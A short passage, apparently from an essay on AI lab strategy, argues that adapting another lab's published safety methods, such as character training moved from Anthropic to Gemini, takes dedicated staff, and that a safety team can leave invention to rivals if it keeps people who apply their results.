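Google DeepMind did better with character training, although adapting Anthropic's published methods to Gemini took weeks of failed attempts. A lab with nobody assigned to that work could have read the same publications and left its model unchanged. Labs also have reasons to delay publication or withhold details. Delaney and colleagues note that safety research can also make a model more capable, so publishing it may help a competitor.

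The chance that nobody else does the work in time, a factor in the earlier worked example, can therefore differ greatly between inventing a method and applying it. Anthropic invented its version of character training without ASAT's help, but nobody outside Google could have applied it to Gemini. A team can reasonably leave much of the inventing to a rival if it keeps a few people who follow the rival's results, try them on its own model and know how to get a change into the next release. In 2025, keeping a few such people would have been a much smaller commitment for ASAT than giving up its focus on future systems.
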